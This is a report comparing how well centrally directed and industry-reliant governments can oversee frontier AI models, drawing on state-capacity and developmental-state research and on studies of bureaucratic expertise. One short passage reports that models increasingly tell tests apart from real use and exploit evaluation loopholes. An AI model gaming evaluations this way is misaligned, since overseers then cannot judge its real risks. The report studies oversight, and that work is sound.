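# State capacity and the quality of AI safety oversight in centralized regimes

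## What is being compared, and what counts as competent oversight?

In AI safety oversight, a public body gains access to AI systems, evaluates them, decides what risk is acceptable, enforces that decision and corrects its own mistakes. This matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

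This report compares centrally directed regimes with industry-reliant ones. In a centrally directed regime, the government sets goals for AI and steers firms, capital and research towards them. China is the largest example, but the group also includes democracies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In an industry-reliant regime, developers do most of the safety testing, and the state depends on their cooperation for access and knowledge. The United States and the United Kingdom fit this description, as does the European Union, although it has more legislation. Comparing how well the two kinds of regime oversee the most capable AI systems means asking about state capacity, a term political scientists have debated for forty years.

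### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through skilled staff, information, money and enforceable authority. Many accounts of it go back to sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984), which distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded but has trouble reaching people out of her sight. Leaders of modern democracies have little despotic power but a lot of infrastructural power, which lets them tax wages at source and call up records on the entire population.

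The two kinds of power vary independently, so a state can have either without the other. Mann rated ancient empires such as Rome high on despotic power and low on infrastructural power, and capitalist democracies the other way round. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended to have high levels of both, but Mann suspected a trade-off even there, because neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did.

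In AI oversight, despotic power is the state's ability to order a company to withdraw a model immediately, without having to persuade a court or legislature. Infrastructural power is the ability to know that the model exists, what it can do, where copies are running and whether the company obeyed.

Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define the idea more exactly. A state adopts a policy *p* to bring about an outcome *y*, and its capacity is the strength of the causal link from *p* to *y*. Money, staff and information are resources that can strengthen the link, but a well-funded office may still change nothing. Because a causal effect depends on what would have happened otherwise, Lindvall and Teorell accept that nobody can measure capacity itself, only the resources behind it. The headcounts and budgets of AI bodies are therefore evidence of what those bodies might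 achieve.

Outcomes can also mislead. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, warn that judging capacity by a state's effects on society confuses a decision not to use power with an inability to use it. They measure capacity through revenue, coercion and administration, and they leave out despotic power because it is closely tied to regime type. They cite Francis Fukuyama's example of the American state, which takes on relatively few tasks but makes and enforces law very effectively within them. A country with no licensing rule for AI models may have decided against one, which is different from having a rule that nobody can apply.

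### Steering, democracy and knowledge

People easily confuse three facts about a country: who steers its AI development, whether it is a democracy, and who has the technical knowledge.

Funding gives a rough idea of who directs AI development. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese private investment that year was only $12.4 billion, but government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's summary of the same report.

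Officials in both Beijing and Washington, however, know less about the models than the companies that build them. In its commentary on the survey, Fudan University notes that industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025.

The regime types below come from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) and describe 2025. The other two columns are rough placements, and some are arguable, especially Japan's.

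| Jurisdiction | Who steers AI development | Regime type | Where technical knowledge mostly sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Central government sets goals; provinces and firms pursue them | Closed autocracy | Domestic firms, then universities and state laboratories |
| UAE | Rulers, through state-backed funds and companies | Closed autocracy | State-linked companies and foreign partners |
| Saudi Arabia | Rulers, through state-backed funds and companies | Closed autocracy | Foreign suppliers and state-linked companies |
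| Singapore | Government agencies, through national strategies | Electoral autocracy | Public agencies, universities and foreign firms |
| Japan | Government sets goals and leaves firms wide freedom | Liberal democracy | Domestic firms and universities; foreign developers at the frontier |
| South Korea | Government, together with large industrial groups | Liberal democracy | Domestic firms |
| Taiwan | Government, together with the chip industry | Liberal democracy | Hardware firms and public research institutes |
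| United States | Private companies | Electoral democracy | Frontier developers |
| United Kingdom | Private companies, with some public funding | Electoral democracy | Private laboratories, universities and a public testing institute |
| European Union | Private companies, under common law | Democracies, except Hungary (electoral autocracy) | Foreign developers, a few domestic firms, universities |

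In V-Dem's scheme, a closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but has too little freedom of expression and association, or voting that isn't fair enough, to count as a democracy. A liberal democracy meets those standards and also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between the types arbitrary in a commentary printed with the report. Taiwan counts as a liberal democracy and the United Kingdom as an electoral one, yet they score 0.70 and 0.69 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1.

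Central direction appears in every kind of regime in the table, from Japan to Saudi Arabia, so evidence about autocracy is not automatically evidence about central direction. Because no autocracy in the table leaves its AI development mainly to private companies, we cannot see what reliance on industry would look like without elections and a free press.

### Five tasks, and a sign of competence for each

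"Good oversight" is too vague to compare across countries. It helps to break it into tasks, because a government can be strong at one and very weak at another.

- Access means getting hold of the model and the information around it. The sign to look for is that officials tested a model before its release and that the developer could not have refused.
- Evaluation means working out what the model can do and how it might fail. A competent evaluator sometimes finds a danger that the developer had missed or had not reported.
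- Decision means settling how much risk is acceptable. Here the sign is a written threshold that predates the test results, followed by a ruling that matches it.
- Enforcement means making the ruling stick. A developer delays, alters or withdraws a model at real commercial cost because the public body required it.
- Correction means noticing errors and repairing them. After an incident or a wrong call, the body changes its tests or its rules, and does so in months.

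Evaluation is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a body that runs a fixed list of questions can pass a dangerous model. Deciding when to act is also difficult because of what they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Enforcement records are hard to interpret from outside. If a regulator has never blocked a model, it may have faced only safe ones, developers may have fixed problems in advance because they feared a refusal, or the regulator may not have dared to block one.

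### The expertise-authority gap

The tasks depend on one another, and the link between evaluation and decision is the most likely to fail. Suppose engineers at a national AI safety institute (a state-backed body that tests advanced models, usually without power to block a release) find that a patient user can get a new model to plan an attack on a water utility. They know how often this works, how much skill it takes and whether the developer's proposed fix would work, but they cannot stop the launch. The ministry with that power employs lawyers and generalists, who receive an alarming summary from the institute and a reassuring one from the developer and cannot tell which is right.

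This is the expertise-authority gap, where the power to decide what happens to a model lies with people who cannot evaluate it, rather than with those who can. The ministry may defer to the company or ban the model out of fear, and either way the three weeks of testing have little effect on the decision. More despotic power would not help, since the ministry already has all the authority it needs. A government can narrow the gap by giving the evaluators a veto, putting technical people inside the deciding body, or specifying in advance which test result triggers which action.

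### Two hypotheses

The case for central direction rests on authority, coordination and speed. A government that already steers the industry can inspect a model without the developer's permission. It can also impose one set of standards, pool scarce experts and computing power, and change the rules without a long legislative fight. One example is China's algorithm registry, described in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026). Since March 2022, major platforms have had to file key details and self-assessments of recommendation systems that can sway public opinion, and to update the filings when the systems change. Few industry-reliant governments routinely get comparable information about company systems.

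Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that Chinese officials who must meet targets from above have strong reasons to adjust what they report, so the central government can end up knowing less even as it collects more measurements. Their evidence comes mostly from surveillance and pandemic control and applies to model testing only by analogy, but officials have an incentive to please their superiors whatever they are reporting on.

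The argument on the other side rests on knowledge, outside scrutiny and rivalry. The people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and a government on good terms with those companies can draw on that understanding instead of trying to reproduce it. Independent researchers, journalists and courts can expose what a regulator missed. Competitors have their own motives for finding faults in each other's products, though rivalry also rewards whoever ships first. But knowledge inside a firm reaches the state only if the firm shares it, and firms are sharing less. Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

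The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to because they concern different tasks. Central direction should work best for access and enforcement, while reliance on industry should work best for evaluation and correction. The first hypothesis would be weakened if compulsory access never revealed a danger, and the second if expert findings never delayed a release.

### Why the comparison is hard

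Very few countries have a frontier developer to oversee. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a looser measure, similarly counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. A comparison of how countries oversee their own models near the frontier is therefore a comparison of the United States and China, which differ in regime, legal system and size of government. Most other countries spend their oversight effort on models developed abroad.

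Regime type also complicates the comparison because it is itself related to state capacity. Bäck and Hadenius (2008), in *Democracy and State Capacity*, found a J-shaped curve. More democracy goes with weaker administration among the most authoritarian states, makes no difference in the middle, and goes with much stronger administration among full democracies. They argue that control from above can work tolerably well in a strict autocracy, and that control from below works once elections, newspapers and voters are all in place. *Awakening Leviathan*, which covers 1960 to 2009, found that democratization substantially raises state capacity in the long run. Simply comparing Beijing with Washington would therefore mix these effects with any effect of central direction.

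The comparison also has a selection problem, because states do not adopt an approach to AI at random, and their reasons for choosing it may also affect how well they do. The most direct evidence comes from *Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025), which examines why eight states (the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia) differ in how centrally they govern AI. It uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small samples in which each case receives a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a set, such as "states with a decentralized approach". The researcher then looks for combinations of conditions whose members nearly always belong to the outcome set too. Sun and Chen tested income per head, AI research capacity and the level of ethical risk as conditions.

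High income together with strong research capacity was sufficient for a decentralized approach, with a consistency of 0.86, where 1 would mean no exceptions. Weak research capacity was the core of both routes to centralization. One route, which describes Russia and Brazil, combined it with high income, and the other, which describes India, combined it with high ethical risk. The decentralized result is less robust, because when Sun and Chen raised the consistency threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, it held only when high ethical risk was added as a third condition. Income alone explains little, since seven of the eight states fall mostly inside the "high income" set.

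If research capacity does push states towards decentralization, it confounds comparisons of competence between centralized and decentralized regimes. A country with many AI researchers is more likely to leave governance to firms and local bodies, and it also has more experts for a public agency to hire. If such countries oversee AI better, the reason might be their researchers rather than decentralization.

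China scores as the most decentralized of the eight, at 0.97, ahead of the United States at 0.88, because the measure draws on local AI policies, participation by non-state actors, open models and datasets, and developer communities. China has many local policies, and Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all run their own AI programmes. But provinces that compete to meet a national target are still under central direction in the sense that matters here, and Sun and Chen cite the State Council's 2017 plan to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.

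Sun and Chen's study explains why states choose a given approach to AI governance, but it does not show which states oversee AI well. It has no measure of whether any state caught a dangerous model or enforced a rule, so its closing preference for a "balanced" approach goes further than its data. It uses income as a proxy for Mann's infrastructural power, which gives Singapore and the United States the same full score regardless of what their officials can do. Because Sun and Chen include openness in their definition of decentralization, their scores cannot test whether central direction reduces outside scrutiny. They measure ethical risk by reported incidents and gaps in internet use, which are very different from the dangers of frontier models. Their sample also omits Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the three democracies that would help most in distinguishing the effects of central direction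 from those of autocracy.

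## What does research on developmental states predict?

The best-known theory of competent central direction is based on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the three democracies missing from Sun and Chen's sample. It describes the developmental state, in which a skilled bureaucracy deliberately guides industrial growth. Chalmers Johnson developed the idea in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) from the history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) between 1925 and 1975. Other scholars extended it to South Korea and Taiwan and, as Carroll and Jarvis note in *Disembedding Autonomy*, to Singapore and more recently China. Of all the relevant research, this work is the most likely to give reason to expect that a state that steers AI can also oversee it well.

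All governments intervene in their economies, so Johnson asked what they intervene for. A regulatory state, such as the United States, sets the rules of competition and lets the market determine which industries exist. A developmental state decides which industries the country ought to have. Soviet planning differed from both because state ownership had become an end in itself, which no evidence of failure could change. Overseeing frontier models is regulatory work, but the theory describes officials who excelled at developmental work.

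### How a developmental state works

In post-war Japan, top graduates of the best universities sat a highly competitive examination for the higher civil service, and those who passed could expect a long career in a ministry. Politicians made no appointments below the minister, so an ambitious official had to impress other officials. The bureaucracy drafted nearly all legislation.

These recruits need an agency that can carry out a plan across industries, because industrial projects depend on one another. A shipyard needs steel plate and a steelworks needs a port, and no firm wants to build first. In Japan, MITI coordinated much of this. Johnson argued that the speed and form of Japanese growth cannot be explained without MITI, though he granted that other agencies mattered and that the state was not always dominant.

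The state enforces its plan by controlling credit. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, reports that half of all domestic credit in South Korea in the 1970s consisted of "policy loans", subsidised lending that served government objectives. Their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points below those of benchmark loans, and borrowers had longer to repay. A government with that much control over lending can reward a firm with cheap loans or deny it credit without passing a law.

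Cheap credit can also lead to waste, since a firm can take the money and make bad steel while tariffs protect it from foreign competition. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) argues that South Korea limited this by disciplining its firms. Subsidies came with performance standards, often for exports, and a firm that missed them risked losing support. Exports were a good test because foreign buyers had no reason to buy bad goods to please Korean officials. Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) describes a related system in Taiwan, where the state used selective subsidies and protection from foreign competition to draw firms into risky investments they would otherwise have avoided.

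Officials need routine exchange with industry because they can set sensible conditions only if they know what firms can do. They meet company managers regularly, gather information about foreign markets and settle disputes among exporters. Retired officials who move into senior company posts help maintain this exchange, with both good and bad effects.

Peter Evans used the term "embedded autonomy" for the successful combination, a bureaucracy close enough to firms to learn from them and independent enough to refuse them. Close ties without independence lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates and firms keep receiving subsidies after they miss their targets. Honest officials who lack ties to firms write plans for machines that nobody can build. Zaire had neither ties nor independence, and Evans classed it as a predatory state that took from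 its people and gave them nothing of value in return. He placed Brazil and India between Zaire and the successful states, and described them as sometimes helping industry and sometimes hindering it.

Both failures could occur in AI oversight. A captured evaluator might accept the developer's own test results, and an isolated one might write careful rules for systems that developers stopped building a year ago.

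### Do better bureaucracies bring faster growth?

The classic case studies have an obvious weakness in that researchers chose countries already famous for growing. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tested the idea on 35 developing countries, using the period from 1970 to 1990. They took 30 from an existing list of "semi-industrialized" economies, including Brazil, Israel, Spain and the four East Asian tigers (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan). They added Haiti, Nigeria, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Zaire, partly to include more weak bureaucracies. Neither Japan nor mainland China is in the sample.

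Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that capitalist growth benefits from officials who are hired on merit and have predictable, rewarding careers. Evans and Rauch turned this idea into a "Weberianness" score. Between 1993 and 1996, they surveyed 126 experts, including scholars, local officials and staff of international organisations. Each expert named the four agencies with the most power over a country's economic policy and answered factual questions about them.

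The score combines ten items. One covers whether the agencies originate policy, and two cover the importance of examinations in recruitment. Three cover how long officials stay, how far they can expect to rise, and how often they move back and forth between government and private-sector jobs. The remaining four cover rewards, including pay relative to private managers (with and without bribes) and whether elite graduates see public service as their best option. Singapore scored highest with 13.5, followed by South Korea with 13 and Taiwan with 12. Kenya scored lowest with 1.

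The basic regression was:

Growth in GDP per head, 1970–1990 (%) = −44.54 − 0.02 × GDP per head in 1965 + 15.77 × average years of schooling in 1965 + 16.05 × Weberianness score

Among countries with the same starting income and schooling, each extra point on the scale went with about 16 percentage points more growth over the two decades. South Korea scored 9.2 points higher than Argentina, which corresponds to about 148 percentage points more growth. The score had almost no correlation with initial income (0.05), so it is unlikely that richer countries scored higher simply because they could pay for better officials. The score also predicted higher investment at the end of the period, which fits the idea that firms invest more when they trust the state to be predictable.

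Much of the result depends on East Asia, however. The standardised coefficient on the score falls from 0.62 to 0.25 once the regression includes an indicator for the four tigers. Adding an indicator for Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa as well makes it statistically insignificant. Evans and Rauch object that using all three regional indicators is an extremely stringent test, because those regions make up more than half the sample. That is fair, but the result still relies heavily on four places that had both good bureaucracies and very fast growth. Pakistan had the same score as Hong Kong, 11, but grew much more slowly.

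The expert ratings are also vulnerable to hindsight, because the experts were describing the 1970s and 1980s from the mid-1990s, when they knew which countries had boomed. Evans and Rauch tried to limit this by asking about facts instead of quality, which probably works for questions about examinations but less well for questions about the prestige of a public career. Evans and Rauch also assumed that the bureaucratic structures were in place before the growth began, based on the experts' comments and the fact that bureaucracies generally change slowly.

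Later research uses much longer records, some going back to 1789, and controls for the fixed characteristics of each country. It suggests that the earlier cross-country regressions vastly overstated the relationship, and it leaves some doubt about whether there is any effect. If there is one, it may work in the short term and be stronger in recent decades. The 16-point estimate is best treated as an upper limit.

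Two findings are still relevant to AI oversight bodies. The score covers only the core economic agencies, so a country may not need good administration everywhere to get results in one field. Countries with high scores also tended to have lower government consumption, which suggests that a capable state need not be large.

Economic growth is only distantly related to a regulator's work. Rauch and Evans (1999), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, proposed a more closely related measure: how outside raters score a government on corruption and red tape. They argued that pay, stable careers and merit recruitment should predict these scores. Honesty is part of good oversight, but an honest official may still be unable to tell a sound model evaluation from a poor one.

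### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

Lane offers better causal evidence, but about a policy instead of a bureaucracy. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government began a drive to build up steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The motive was military, because the United States had announced that it would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. Foreign lenders were sceptical, and the World Bank had blocked an earlier steel mill because it saw no comparative advantage in Korean steel. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

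Lane uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the gap between targeted and other manufacturing industries in each year up to 1986 with the gap in 1972. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Their output moved in parallel from 1967 to 1972, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

The targeted industries expanded their output by more than 100% relative to the other industries, and their labour productivity was more than 15% higher. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. The other industries did not shrink, so the gap doesn't come from their decline. Industries that bought inputs from the targeted sectors also grew, but the targeted sectors' own suppliers gained little. Much of the export success appeared only after the policy had ended, so an assessment in 1978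 would have missed it.

This is good evidence that a state can build industries that the market would not have built at the time. Lane does not estimate the drive's costs or its effect on the whole economy, so we cannot tell from his study whether it was worthwhile. He also does not measure the quality of the officials, though he thinks success probably depended on it. South Korea was an autocracy in these years, after Park took full power in a self-coup in late 1972, so the Korean estimates cannot separate the effect of central direction from that of Park's despotic power.

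### Does skill at growth carry over to safety?

None of this research measures safety. Lane's data cover outcomes such as output, employment, prices and exports, so a shipyard that launched more ships while injuring more workers would look like a success. The developmental state's strengths will carry over to AI oversight only if they did not depend on having growth as the goal, and there are several reasons to think they partly did.

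Growth is easy to measure. South Korea wanted heavy and chemical products to make up half of its exports by 1980, and anyone could follow progress in the trade statistics. AI safety is harder to measure because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a serious AI accident at 1% a year and a bad one lets it rise to 5%. The good regulator has a 95% chance of going five years without an accident, but the bad one still has a 77% chance. A leader who initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be good or bad could be only 55% confident that it was good after five years without an accident. Promoting safety officials on results would therefore mostly reward luck, although the same practice works tolerably well for steel.

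Firms also have different incentives to share information with officials. A Korean shipbuilder that wanted a policy loan had reason to show officials its order book and explain what it lacked. An AI developer that tells officials its new model can help someone attack a power grid risks a delay. If its chips and public funding also depend on launching by a national deadline, it has even more reason to hide the danger, so the kind of performance conditions that disciplined Korean industry would increase concealment.

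The contrast is only partial, because firms seeking cheap credit also have reason to exaggerate. A state that controls credit or chips can punish a developer more severely for hiding a fault than a state that relies on industry can. But it has to discover the fault first, which takes people who can test the model themselves.

Korean planners could also follow Japan's example, which Lane describes as something close to a blueprint for the drive, with some components borrowed from a Japanese plan for 1958 to 1968. A country whose AI developers trail the frontier can likewise borrow some safety tests from abroad, but nobody has a ready-made test for a capability that no earlier model had.

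The Japanese bureaucrats whom Johnson studied worked largely beyond the reach of the courts, so they could act quickly with little fear of being overruled. Markets still corrected some of their mistakes, because products that nobody wanted went unsold. Sales may not expose mistakes in AI safety oversight, because a badly evaluated model can still sell very well.

### The dual mandate

A government that wants to regulate a new technology is likely to turn to the lead agency, because it already has experts, authority and contacts in industry. The agency then has a dual mandate, to promote the technology and to regulate its safety.

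This gives officials more reason to approve models than to block them. When an official approves a national champion's model on schedule, superiors see the benefit at once, while any harm from a wrong approval may appear only years later, after the official has moved to another post. If the official rightly blocks a dangerous model, nobody sees the harm that was prevented, and the developer will say that the delay was pointless. Decisions can therefore drift towards approval even if nobody is corrupt. Hopes of a second career in industry also favour approval, as does institutional pride, because a ministry that announces a serious danger in AI also reveals a problem with its own programme.

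Having the ministry that promotes an industry also oversee its safety has some advantages. The ministry understands the technology and the drawbacks of delay, and it has a long-term interest in preventing disasters that turn the public against the industry. Moving safety to a separate body can widen the expertise-authority gap if the experts stay in the ministry. Japan combined the two roles in nuclear power, keeping the safety agency inside MITI's successor until after the Fukushima accident. Industry-reliant governments can also create dual mandates, but the temptation is greater where a lead agency already runs the sector.

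Defenders of central direction can reply that the same recruitment and discipline would serve safety if leaders made safety a target, since entrance examinations are not specific to economic growth. Evans and Rauch argue that officials who won their posts on merit identify with their colleagues and share their norms, and that those who expect decades of promotion have more to lose from a bribe. They also expect long careers to lengthen officials' time horizons, which ought to matter even more for preventing rare disasters than for building a steel industry. Leaders can also redirect such a bureaucracy quickly. South Korea's industrial drive was a response to a security threat, and from 1973 the government used credit, tax rules and import duties to support the chosen sectors. Leaders who feared frontier AI as much as Park feared North Korea could presumably do something similar.

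The reply is convincing about staff, money and authority, but less so about information. Leaders who reward officials for having no accidents will receive reports of no accidents, which is the problem Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Leaders would do better to reward officials for finding problems. They could count the dangers that officials discover before release, or have an outside team plant a hidden fault in a test model and see whether the evaluators catch it. South Korea had export orders as a check on false reporting, and AI safety oversight would need a similar check.

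### Three predictions for AI institutions

If the research on bureaucracies is right, the quality of AI evaluation should vary more with how evaluation bodies hire and promote staff than with regime type. Bodies that recruit technical staff on merit, pay them reasonably close to private rates and offer them opportunities for promotion should find dangers that developers missed, whether or not the government steers the industry. Bodies with broad powers but few such staff should collect many filings and find little in them. Regular discoveries by bodies with few such staff would count against this prediction.

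The argument about dual mandates implies that a ministry that both promotes AI and judges its safety will seldom delay a product that the national plan depends on, and will enforce its rules mainly against smaller firms and minor breaches. Exceptions should occur where leaders have tied officials' careers to safety. If such a ministry held back a flagship model for months without that pressure from leaders, it would be evidence against the prediction.

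Finally, officials in centrally directed regimes will probably know more about what their firms can build than about how the firms' systems fail. Developers will readily discuss capabilities and computing needs, because that brings chips and contracts, but will report incidents late or only when forced to. Comparing the faults in official filings with those that independent researchers find in the same models would test this prediction. A close match would count against it, since it would mean that firms report faults to the state as readily as they once shared their order books.

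## What makes a public agency expert?

Hiring talented people on merit gives an agency only part of the expertise it needs, because officials learn much of their work on the job. A new AI evaluator with a doctorate in machine learning still has to learn what the law lets an inspector demand, how developers describe weak safeguards when they want quick approval, and how to report a test result so that a minister can act on it. This takes years of effort, and the official may get little in return.

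### Why officials bother to learn

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) treats expertise as an investment that officials make only if they expect to benefit from it. Its mathematical model has a legislature and an official, who can serve for up to two periods. In each period the legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, who then chooses a policy *x* within those limits. The outcome is *x* + *ω*, where *ω* covers everything the official does not control, such as how dangerous a new technology turns out to be. An official who has invested *c* in becoming an expert knows *ω* before choosing and can allow for it, while other officials have to guess.

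Some officials, the "zealots", care about the outcome, although they want a somewhat different one from the legislature. The "slackers" care only about money. Because the private sector pays more in the second period, slackers never train, and they leave as soon as they can. In simplified notation, a zealot trains if

*G*₁ + *p* × [*G*₂ − (*w* − *r*)] > *c*

*G*₁ is what the zealot gains from better-informed policy in the first period, and *p* is the chance that an official who wants to stay can do so. *G*₂ is the gain from setting policy in the second period, with the extra discretion the legislature gives experts, instead of leaving it to a successor. An official who stays also gives up the difference between private pay *w* and government pay *r*. Gailmard and Patty assume that training costs more than it returns in a single period, so *G*₁ alone never justifies it.

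Officials therefore need both job security and influence. Without job security (*p* = 0), the second period drops out of the calculation. Gailmard and Patty write that "The future by itself is useless", because experts with secure jobs but no discretion can't change anything.

Suppose an official must spend 10 units of effort learning to evaluate AI models, and each later year in the job brings the official a benefit worth 4 units if leaders follow the official's advice and nothing if they ignore it.

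| Expected years in the job | Chance that leaders follow the advice | Expected return | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 5 × 0.8 × 4 = 16 | Yes |
| 2 | 80% | 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 | No |
| 5 | 40% | 5 × 0.4 × 4 = 8 | No |

Training is worthwhile for an official only if the number of years they expect to stay, multiplied by the chance that leaders will follow their advice, exceeds 2.5. An official who expects to stay five years needs leaders to follow the advice more than half the time. A safety institute with permanent staff can fail this test if ministers ignore its reports, and so can a powerful office whose staff leave after 18 months.

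In the model, a government ends up with either a "regime of clerkship", in which officials have no discretion, learn nothing and soon leave, or "politicized competence", in which all the experts have strong views about policy. It can't have neutral experts, because nobody without a stake in the policy would make the effort to become an expert.

The people most willing to give up a large salary to test AI models for catastrophic risks are likely those who already worry about such risks. A government in a hurry to deploy AI may not trust them. Gailmard and Patty show that if officials' preferences are far enough from the legislature's, the legislature gives them no discretion, and then none of them acquire expertise. A ministry with a dual mandate could have the same effect without dismissing anyone, by overruling its evaluators until the good ones stop trying.

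The model also suggests that weaker job protection can reduce expertise before anyone loses a job. The Partnership for Public Service's *The politicization of federal leadership* reports that the career Senior Executive Service in the United States has shrunk by 30%. A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, is expected to strip civil service protections from tens of thousands of employees in policy roles. Officials who expect to lose their protection have less reason to start learning something that will take three years to become useful.

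### Why strict orders do not fix a weak agency

Orders from a leader, even one with plenty of authority, tend not to produce good work where the bureaucracy is weak. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty 2004) explains why. Officials who carry out policy imprecisely can break a rule even when they try to follow it, so obedience gives them little protection from punishment and they have less reason to obey.

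Suppose a minister orders evaluators to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and punishes anyone whose report proves wrong. In a capable agency, careful work cuts an evaluator's chance of a wrong report from 50% to 5%. In a weak agency, with poor tools and patchy access, it cuts the chance only to 40%. The same punishment therefore gives evaluators in the capable agency four and a half times as much reason to be careful as those in the weak one. The minister could make the punishment harsher, but in the weak agency it would fall on 40% of the careful evaluators, who might then leave.

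Leaders may also have little reason to repair such an agency. Huber and McCarty describe a trap in which politicians in low-capacity states gain too little from reforming either the bureaucracy or other institutions that policy depends on, such as courts. Their argument, like Gailmard and Patty's, is theoretical, but it suggests that a centrally directed regime with weak evaluators would get less from its extra authority than its laws imply.

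### Evidence from real bureaucracies

None of the main field studies covers AI, and few cover safety. But they measure things that the theories only assume, including how much individual officials and agencies differ.

Public agencies and their staff differ widely in effectiveness, at least in buying supplies. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studies 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. It compares prices for the same narrowly defined goods. Many procurement officers worked with several organisations, and many organisations with several officers, which allowed the study to separate their effects. When an organisation switched to a more effective officer, the prices it paid fell sharply. Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, with each accounting for about half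 of that share. Raising the worst quarter of buyers to the level of the 75th percentile would have cut spending by about 12%, or $10 billion a year.

The even split suggests that a government may not be able to fix its AI institute by hiring a few stars, since the organisation around them may matter as much as they do. Best and colleagues also found that the effect of a rule depended on who applied it. Russia introduced a preference for domestic goods, under which winning bidders who supplied foreign goods received only 85% of their bid. Prices fell by 12% where the least effective quarter of buyers applied the rule, but by only 0.7% where the most effective quarter did. A country that copies another's system of pre-release review may likewise get a very different result. The exact figures don't apply to AI oversight, because the price of a box of paper is easy to compare, while a missed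 danger in a model may stay hidden for years.

Better pay helps attract more capable applicants. In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment in which each of 106 recruitment sites was randomly assigned to advertise a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. These sites also drew 26% more applicants, but that difference was not statistically significant.

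The higher salary also raised the share of selected candidates who took the job from 43% to 58%. Applicants at the higher salary scored slightly higher on a test of public service motivation, despite the common worry that money attracts people who don't care about public service. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by a research network that runs experiments on poverty, notes that the study did not examine whether the better applicants did better work.

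The main difficulty for AI agencies is the size of the pay gap. One of the two Mexican salaries was below the applicants' previous average of 4,276 pesos, and the other was above it. If an AI company offers an engineer $800,000 and a public institute offers $150,000, a one-third increase brings the institute's offer to only $200,000. That may attract a recent graduate or someone who already wants to leave the company, but probably few leading researchers. The result on motivation is more encouraging, though nobody knows whether it would hold for a salary five times the normal government rate.

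Managers can help or hinder the capable people an agency hires. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined a survey of management in the Nigerian civil service with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects. An increase of one standard deviation in officials' autonomy was associated with project completion rates about 18% higher. The same increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with rates about 14% lower. These are correlations, and some managers may have tightened monitoring because projects were already failing.

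The finding about autonomy plausibly extends to AI evaluation, where a manager can't write down in advance every way a model might fail. An evaluator who notices something odd should be free to drop the planned test and investigate. But that freedom also lets an evaluator overlook something as a favour to a developer. Agencies can reduce this risk by having a second team repeat part of the work, which leaves the first team free to choose its methods.

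Leaders also affect performance through the people they appoint. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) studies the British Empire's Colonial Office, where the minister in London appointed governors at his own discretion until 1930. The data cover 456 governors and 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university. Because ministers changed about every three years, the same governor could be connected one year and unconnected the next.

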